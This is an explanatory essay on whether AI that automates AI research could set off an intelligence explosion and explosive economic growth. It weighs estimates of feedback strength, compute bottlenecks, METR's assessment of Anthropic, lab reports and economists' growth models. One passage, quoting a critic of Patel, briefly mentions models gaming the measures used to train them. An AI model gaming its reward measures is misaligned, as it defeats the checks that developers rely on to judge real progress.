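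Even AI that did all AI research might not cause an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves AI so fast that progress accelerates sharply, because an explosion requires λ/β to be above 1. The mathematician I. J. Good left out this condition when he wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### Estimates of the ratio

We can estimate the ratio λ/β from past data without estimating λ and β separately. If efficiency grew at a steady rate while people did the research, the growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. Then λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

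In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and AI companies' staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. The next table compares this ratio with estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Software studied | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
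| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The ratio also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If staff grew 2.4-fold a year, Patel and Han's efficiency gain of 1.6 times a year gives a ratio of 0.55, while Ho's best guess of 10 times gives 2.7.

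The estimate also depends on what counts as research effort. Companies' supply of chips has grown faster than their staff. If chips count for half of the effort and their supply has grown 3.3-fold a year, Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 falls to about 0.9.

### Experiments need computing power

The strongest objection to an intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips could think of far more ideas than they could test.

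How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number saying how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcest input limits output. If labour *L* and experiments *K* count equally, a standard formula for research effort is:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). The table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

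| Elasticity | Research effort rises to | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 (no change) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 270 times | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an intelligence explosion is impossible on fixed chips, because no amount of AI labour could more than double research effort. At 0.8, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching the ceiling. At 1, there is no ceiling, but research effort grows only with the square root of labour, so λ/β has to be above 2 rather than 1 for an explosion. None of the central estimates in the earlier table is that high.

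Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should shift strongly towards chips as they become relatively cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, they found that the two replace each other easily, with an elasticity above 1.

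They then allowed for the growing size of the best models. If useful experiments have to be close to the size of the best model, a company with ten times the chips and a model ten times as large can run no more experiments than before. On this measure, compute and labour were complements, with an elasticity near zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive. Data from the same four companies fit either almost no bottleneck or an almost complete one, depending on how small an experiment can be while still teaching researchers something about a large model.

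Progress could also stall if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Total compute falls by almost half, and further work on that step saves almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such short-lived gains "growth spurts". They are most likely where a program can easily check the result, as when AI speeds up the code that runs on a chip. If that code already reaches 50% of the chip's peak speed, AI can at most double its speed.

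### More researchers or better ones

The feedback equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in *efficiency* (how much research a chip delivers on tasks AI can already do) from progress in *capability* (the share of research tasks AI can do).

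An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measured capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of 96 of its tasks. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, where anything above 1 is enough, but only 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with plausible inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

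The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't a probability, as Tadepalli warns. The model also leaves out experiments and the compute for training new models, and requiring either could only lower the figure. The simulations are more useful for showing that the missing measurement is efficiency growth. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The recent speed-up in time horizons changes little, because it strengthens the return that was already high enough.

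### Loops that include chips and money

Better AI can also help companies get more chips by improving chip design or by earning money to buy them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study these connections in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, progress in one area makes research in others more productive, and economic output pays for more investment.

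Several feedback loops can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. As an invented example, suppose a 1% improvement in software adds 0.6% to the amount of new software progress each year and 0.5% to that of chips, while a 1% improvement in chips adds 0.6% to chip progress and 0.5% to software progress. Software's growth rate would fall if it relied only on its own effect, because 0.6 is below the required 1. When both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1%, so growth speeds up. With any number of areas, growth speeds up if the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, a measure of how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above 1.

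This makes an eventual acceleration more likely than the software equation alone implies, but also slower. A better training method can spread through a company in weeks, while a new chip factory takes four to five years to build.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

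The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR estimates about 2 overall, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

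Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers. Even so, this is the best evidence so far on the fourth premise, because METR examined how fast the models improved as well as how busy the researchers were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

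Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers' productivity to much more than double. Suppose compute growth and better software each account for half of progress. If only software speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra arrives at a productivity uplift of very roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

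Those self-reports deserve some doubt. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and thought it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good as it used to be, but some of his colleagues disagree.

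METR's estimate also bears on the argument about experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, AI labour can at most double research effort, so it could not have tripled software progress. If AI has doubled overall progress, software progress must have tripled, and experiments can't yet be that severe a bottleneck. But if the true speed-up is 1.4, software needs to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and a severe bottleneck is still possible.

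### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

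OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that the company's agents succeeded in October at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

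These real tasks are better evidence than a benchmark, but the success rate doesn't measure how much faster researchers work. Suppose a researcher hands over three-hour tasks, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the 54% that fail. The average task then takes 2.1 hours of the researcher's time instead of three, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Running many agents at once could raise this, as long as the researcher has time to check their work.

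Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing regular figures on how much of the work AI does, and reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated that work was. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

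Having Claude judge its own contribution is an obvious weakness, but its judgments would have to become much more generous within six months to explain a rise from 1% to 26%. The 26% figure is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. If that share of the work took no human time at all, researchers would work only 1.35 times as fast. To work ten times as fast, they would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as they could without AI.

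### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research will follow the same path as mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks this would produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

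One objection is that AI has mostly solved problems that people had already posed. Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept is often worth more to them than a list of proofs. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and will use one that nobody understands. They would gain enormously from a machine that kept trying combinations of known ideas. He gives the transformer as an example. An AI researcher he knows believes that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

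The argument also depends on AI research being easy to check. Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that good measures exist, such as a model's error on text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that companies have improved their training text mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers can do without experts in other subjects.

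Patel is probably right that much of AI research consists of well-defined problems, but the comparison with mathematics leaves out how much computing it takes to check an answer. A low success rate matters little for proofs that a computer can check. Testing a new training method, however, requires training a model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. If nine out of ten AI-generated methods fail only at large scale, finding the one that works could take most of a company's chips. Patel's argument, like Whitfill and Wu's, therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is unknown.

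### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI too, just to maintain the present pace.

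*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to check an estimate like this. By its figures, making software ten times as efficient takes about ten times the research effort and adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the process to sustain itself, those 15 points must raise research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point.

The paper compares this with a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was close to zero. A fourfold uplift compounded over 16 points is 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop requires. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and research effort rises by less than the uplift because labour is only part of research.

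The next table allows for this by counting experiments as half of research effort, with an elasticity of 1. A loop strength of 1 means the process sustains itself.

| Uplift for researchers | Rise in research effort | Gain per index point | Loop strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 7.5% | 0.47 |
| 4, ignoring experiments | 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |

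With an uplift of 2, the loop is about seven times too weak, which is in the middle of Naam's range. With Cotra's uplift of 10, it is about half as strong as it needs to be. Much of the disagreement between the optimists and Naam could therefore be about how much AI helps researchers today.

Even people who build AI disagree widely about how soon it will speed up their research. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a discussion on Patel's podcast about when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years, and the researcher Charlie O'Neill said five to ten. By November, Cotra thought Anthropic might already have reached that point.

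The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the averages in the table would not show. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. If half of the 16 points came after September (a guess), the recent gain was about 15% per point, or about half that after allowing for experiments.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Naam argued, before METR published its assessment, that progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's results count against that, at least for Anthropic and for tasks with clear answers. But progress can double in speed without the acceleration sustaining itself. If each unit of progress brings another half unit by speeding up research, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so progress settles at twice its old speed. In general, if each unit brings another *x* units, the speed is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *x*), as long as *x* is below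 1.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, 0.1 to 0.2, would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to strengths of about 0.2 to 0.7, which is above Naam's estimate but below what an explosion would require. This conversion assumes that the speed of progress has settled. The loop is stronger if the speed is still rising, and weaker if companies got a one-time gain from adopting coding agents.

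The most informative evidence will come from whether the pace keeps rising. If METR repeats its measurement in late 2027 and finds that Anthropic is still improving its models at about twice the old rate, the loop is probably doing little more than helping to offset rising difficulty. Lambert expects something like this and calls it "lossy self-improvement". If the rate has reached four or five times the old one without faster growth in compute, Patel's forecast will look much more likely.

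Companies could provide some evidence sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly giving some research teams more AI labour and others more computing power for experiments, which would measure the elasticity directly. It would be easier to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish the training compute of their recent models so outsiders can estimate how fast efficiency is growing.

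These measurements would not show whether faster AI research makes AI better at everything else. The same paper describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which models rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and improving their own training, but much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Patel expects general methods to extend the gains to other work, as happened with the transformer, which researchers built for translation but which also worked for other text tasks and images. If they don't, AI research could become several times faster while most jobs change slowly.

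## How automation would change economic growth

The argument's last premise is that growth rises across the whole economy once machines do enough of the world's work. If machines can do all of it, most standard growth models predict explosive growth of 30% a year or more. If people remain essential for even a small part, the same models predict anything from a slight boost to an enormous one. Forecasts range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to 30% growth by 2040.

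### When money can buy workers

Companies can build more machines whenever they have the money, but they can't increase the supply of human workers in the same way. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why this difference matters so much for economic growth.

Suppose a country doubles its machines, buildings and research budget but keeps the same number of workers. Machines and buildings have a weight of about 0.3 in production, so doubling them multiplies output by 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23. Estimates for the United States suggest that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32 ≈ 1.25. Together these multiply output by about 1.54. Because output has less than doubled, the next doubling of machines, buildings and research is harder to afford, and growth slows unless the workforce grows.

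If AI can do any worker's job, money can buy more workers and researchers as well as more machines. Doubling the machines and workers doubles output, and the new ideas from doubling the researchers multiply it by another 1.25, so output rises to 2.5 times its original level. Each round of investment then more than pays for the next, and growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this happens even if doubling the machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, multiplies output by only 1.6 instead of 2.

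In the equations, output then becomes infinite on a fixed date, which is impossible. But a model that breaks down at extreme growth rates can still correctly predict a rise in annual growth from 3% to 30%.

Growth could also explode without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI worker produces as much as an average American and that the economy invests part of its output in more AI workers and equipment. Leaving out wear and tear, their result amounts to:

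growth rate = 30% × savings rate × ($150,000 / cost of an AI worker)^0.7

An AI worker would cost an estimated $15,000, the 2023 price of enough chips to match a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. With a savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country, growth would then be 30% a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as many operations, growth would fall to 6%. If every AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot, roughly the price of an industrial welding machine, growth would be about 7%. The case for rapid growth is therefore much stronger for automating office work than physical work, at least until robots become cheap.

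AI workers would also have to be numerous. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly matching a very uncertain estimate for the human brain. By that estimate, the 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 could provide as much computing power as roughly 20 million brains. If that stock grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach about two billion by the end of 2030, but this growth depends on investors continuing to pay for the chips.

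### Ten thousand years of growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) compares two historical trends that suggest different futures. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But over the past 10,000 years, the growth rate of world output has risen more and more quickly. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to the world output data reaches infinity in 2047.

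One theory explains why economic growth accelerated for most of history and then stopped accelerating. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer brought extra people. AI could restore the loop if extra output paid for more AI systems and those systems produced more ideas.

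The evidence for the theory is weaker than the neat curve makes it look. Historians have to guess at output thousands of years ago, and researchers dispute how well gradual acceleration fits the data. The date of 2047 deserves very little weight because growth has been roughly constant since 1900, while the curve kept rising.

Recent history also gives a reason to doubt that automation will speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by the economist Charles Jones, who points out that American growth stayed at about 2% a year despite electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth didn't change over that period either. Perhaps growth would have fallen below 2% without these inventions.

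Davidson can answer that none of the earlier technologies replaced people in general, so none restored the loop. That is a good answer if AI does, but if AI is another very useful tool, the 150-year record is a better guide to future growth.

Economists who forecast growth have mostly relied on that record. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. However, the survey showed them growth data only for the twentieth century and didn't mention AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most work.

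### GATE

Epoch AI combined the steps from computing power to growth in one simulation, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The model has three parts:

- **AI development.** The economy invests in chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software. These determine its effective compute.
- **Automation.** Compute used for training determines what share of work tasks AI can do. Compute used for running models determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks.
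- **The wider economy.** People, AI, machines and a fixed resource such as land produce output. People consume some of it, and the rest goes into more AI and other capital.

The simulation repeats this for each year and produces paths for output, consumption, investment, the split of compute between training and use, and the share of tasks AI can do. Users can change the inputs, including how much effective compute full automation requires, how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others, and how costly it is to build capacity quickly.

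GATE's results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that enough effective compute automates every task. Because the model assumes this disputed claim, explosive growth in the model isn't evidence that full automation is possible. The model does show what would follow, and how soon, if a given amount of compute were enough for full automation.

The other is that a single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows in advance how AI will develop. Such a planner would start building data centres long before AI earned much money. Real investors don't know whether AI will pay off, and companies don't receive all the benefits of their research. Epoch AI offers optional settings that account for both problems and should slow investment.

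GATE also leaves out shortages of data, technical progress unrelated to AI, and the difference between physical and mental tasks. Users have to choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. The model is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting a growth rate.

### If only some tasks become free

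Economists who expect slower growth mostly doubt that machines will do every task. They think of the economy as a chain of interdependent tasks, limited by its weakest link. A standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although the rest of the machine worked. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to these weak links.

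Suppose a job takes ten hours and a machine makes nine of them instant. The job now takes one hour, so a worker can do ten times as many jobs, but improving the machine's part of the work any further adds nothing. An economy behaves the same way when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share *s* of today's spending become free and nothing else changes, then:

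output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When the elasticity σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s*). In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, the workers and machines that used to do the free tasks move to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by a further 1 / (1 − *s*).

| Share of tasks that become free | Output at elasticity 0.3 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.5, if workers and machines move |
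| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Sceptics can use this formula to point out that unlimited free output in half the economy would only double the total. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free software would make the country about 2% richer. But raising the automated share from 90% to 99% would multiply output by ten, as much as automating the first 90% would, which supports the optimists. The disagreement is therefore about how much work will still need people. Under the formula, output would be ten times higher if people remained essential for 1% of today's work rather than 10%.

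The formula also explains why growth could stay slow for a long time and then rise suddenly. Suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of tasks every year, the elasticity is 0.5, and workers don't move to other tasks. Output grows by 2% in the year the automated share rises from 50% to 51%, and doubles in the year it rises from 98% to 99%. Both sides should therefore expect slow growth in the early years, so it can't show which of them is right.

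Timing matters too, because these are one-time gains. A tenfold rise counts as explosive growth only if it takes less than about nine years. Over 30 years, growth would average 8% a year.

The elasticity is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. These are different quantities. The first includes companies' decisions to give a task to a machine instead of a person, which should make it higher, so the range is probably too optimistic for the formula. But nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks for an economy in which AI does most of them.

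### Weak links over time

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones) connects weak links to *Baumol's cost disease*. When machines make something much cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with food. Total growth then depends less on the fast-improving part of the economy and more on the slow-improving part.

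In one simulation, companies automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left are essential and expensive. If machines take over every task in producing goods, growth keeps accelerating. If they take over every task in research, output becomes infinite in a finite time. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, output also becomes infinite in a finite time if machines take over a large enough share of both production and research.

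Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity from then until 2023 would not have happened, even though existing machines would have kept improving. Growth came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

They then ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free. They assume that this work accounts for half of what workers earn, or a third of GDP, and use an elasticity of 0.3. In their model, output then rises by less than 20%. But this assumes that everything else stays fixed, and the model gives much larger increases if the economy adjusts.

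| What happens after cognitive work becomes free | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else changes | 1.2 times |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 1.5 times |
| They move, and investment raises capital in line with output | 2.7 times |

Spread over ten years, these gains would add about 2, 4 or 10 percentage points to annual growth. The last figure is too high for a single decade, because building that much capital and retraining displaced workers both take time. Still, even if weak links greatly limit the gains, growth could be far higher than rich countries have ever experienced.

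Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Companies initially automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year in the slow simulation and 4% in the fast one. Automating all cognitive work within ten years would mean nearly 7% a year, so the case Jones and Tonetti treat as extreme is slower than many AI forecasters expect.

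Their historical measurements are also fragile. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. In the fastest case in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth is 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%, because he or she expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and thinks they now mainly lack ordinary hardware engineering, data and computing power.

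The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots. For evidence, the blog extends METR's time-horizon trend from software to physical work. That is a big leap, because METR's software tasks don't test whether a machine can rewire an old building or calm a confused patient, two of the jobs Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

Another reply is that growth statistics can be a poor measure of AI's effects. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) argues that total growth could stagnate while AI transforms large parts of the economy and living standards rise greatly. For example, if medicines and legal advice became almost free, people would be much better off even if haircuts and childcare came to dominate GDP.

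### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average saving in cost:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The result is the rise in total factor productivity over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07% a year. He lowers the decade figure to under 0.55% because many future uses of AI will involve tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

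Acemoglu calculated each input by multiplying two numbers. He took about 20% of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that using AI would be worth the cost for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Based on early experiments with chatbots, he assumed that AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the exposed tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by 14.4%.

The calculation relies on *Hulten's theorem*. If an activity accounts for 2% of the economy's spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.2% of its spending. There is no need to trace how the saving spreads, because in a competitive economy the price of each input already reflects what it could produce elsewhere. The theorem is exact only for small changes, and it covers only cheaper ways of doing things people already do.

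The theorem is a useful check on exaggerated claims. The affected tasks make up 4.6% of costs, so even if AI made them completely free, productivity could rise by only about 5%. But the theorem doesn't identify which tasks AI will affect. The calculation also leaves out the value of an AI finding a cure for a disease, because that doesn't make an existing task cheaper.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, including research. According to the article, productivity growth could double if deep learning let more scientific fields make progress by using more computing power. Acemoglu's method counts each saving once, so it misses the new savings that faster research would bring every year.

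His inputs also look low for 2026. The figure of 23% came from research on computer vision done when using AI was much more expensive. *AI and Scale* (2026) projects that computer vision alone will spread to 23% of American firms by 2035, and that these firms will employ 60% of workers, because large firms are more likely to adopt a system when they can spread the cost of training it over more work. On the size of the savings, the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports studies in which AI cut task times by 15% to more than 50%.

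The effect of changing the inputs is easy to calculate.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| AI is worth using for all exposed work | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI also halves the labour needed | 20% | 27% | 5% |
| AI halves the labour needed for half of all work | 50% | 27% | 13% |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, their own estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about 7% over a decade, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

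The first row is hard to defend as a forecast of what is technically possible, because the best models in 2026 match professionals on many self-contained tasks. But they do much worse on messier work, and the last row would require AI to help reliably with half of everything people do, including much physical work.

Even the last row adds only about 1.3 percentage points a year. Better inputs can therefore make Acemoglu's estimate 20 times larger and still leave it far below 30% growth. Reaching 30% requires AI to replace people almost completely or keep making research faster.

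### Land, energy and the speed of building

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth and thought most of them unlikely to prevent it. They still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, partly because several modest obstacles can add up.

One obstacle is that AI can't create land or natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu respond with rough upper limits on output. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold before energy or land ran out, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years. Such limits would determine how long explosive growth lasts, but wouldn't stop it from starting.

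The speed of construction is a more serious problem. An economy growing 30% a year would have to double its power supply every 2.6 years unless it used less energy for each unit of output. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI would help to build things faster, and they find that delays of a few years lower growth only slightly in their model. They also point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%. But China was copying technology and methods that richer countries had already developed, so its record is limited evidence that a leading economy could grow 30% a year.

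Climate change would reduce the gains as well. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. In their scenario of an AI-driven industrial revolution, output per person is growing by 4.1% a year in 2100. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.8°C of warming, and the damage cancels about a quarter of its economic benefits. With the best carbon tax, the loss falls to about 1%. Governments could therefore avoid most of the loss, at least at 4% growth. The study doesn't cover growth of 30%, which would increase emissions far faster unless energy became clean first.

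### Laws and the demand for people

Governments could slow growth by restricting the training of large models or by reserving certain work for people. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions on training would last. They think governments could enforce limits on training runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP for some time, because runs that large need so much hardware. GPT-6 Astra's training used just under that amount. But as methods improve, developers will need less computing power to reach the same ability, and enforcement will require ever more surveillance.

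They also point to Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans.

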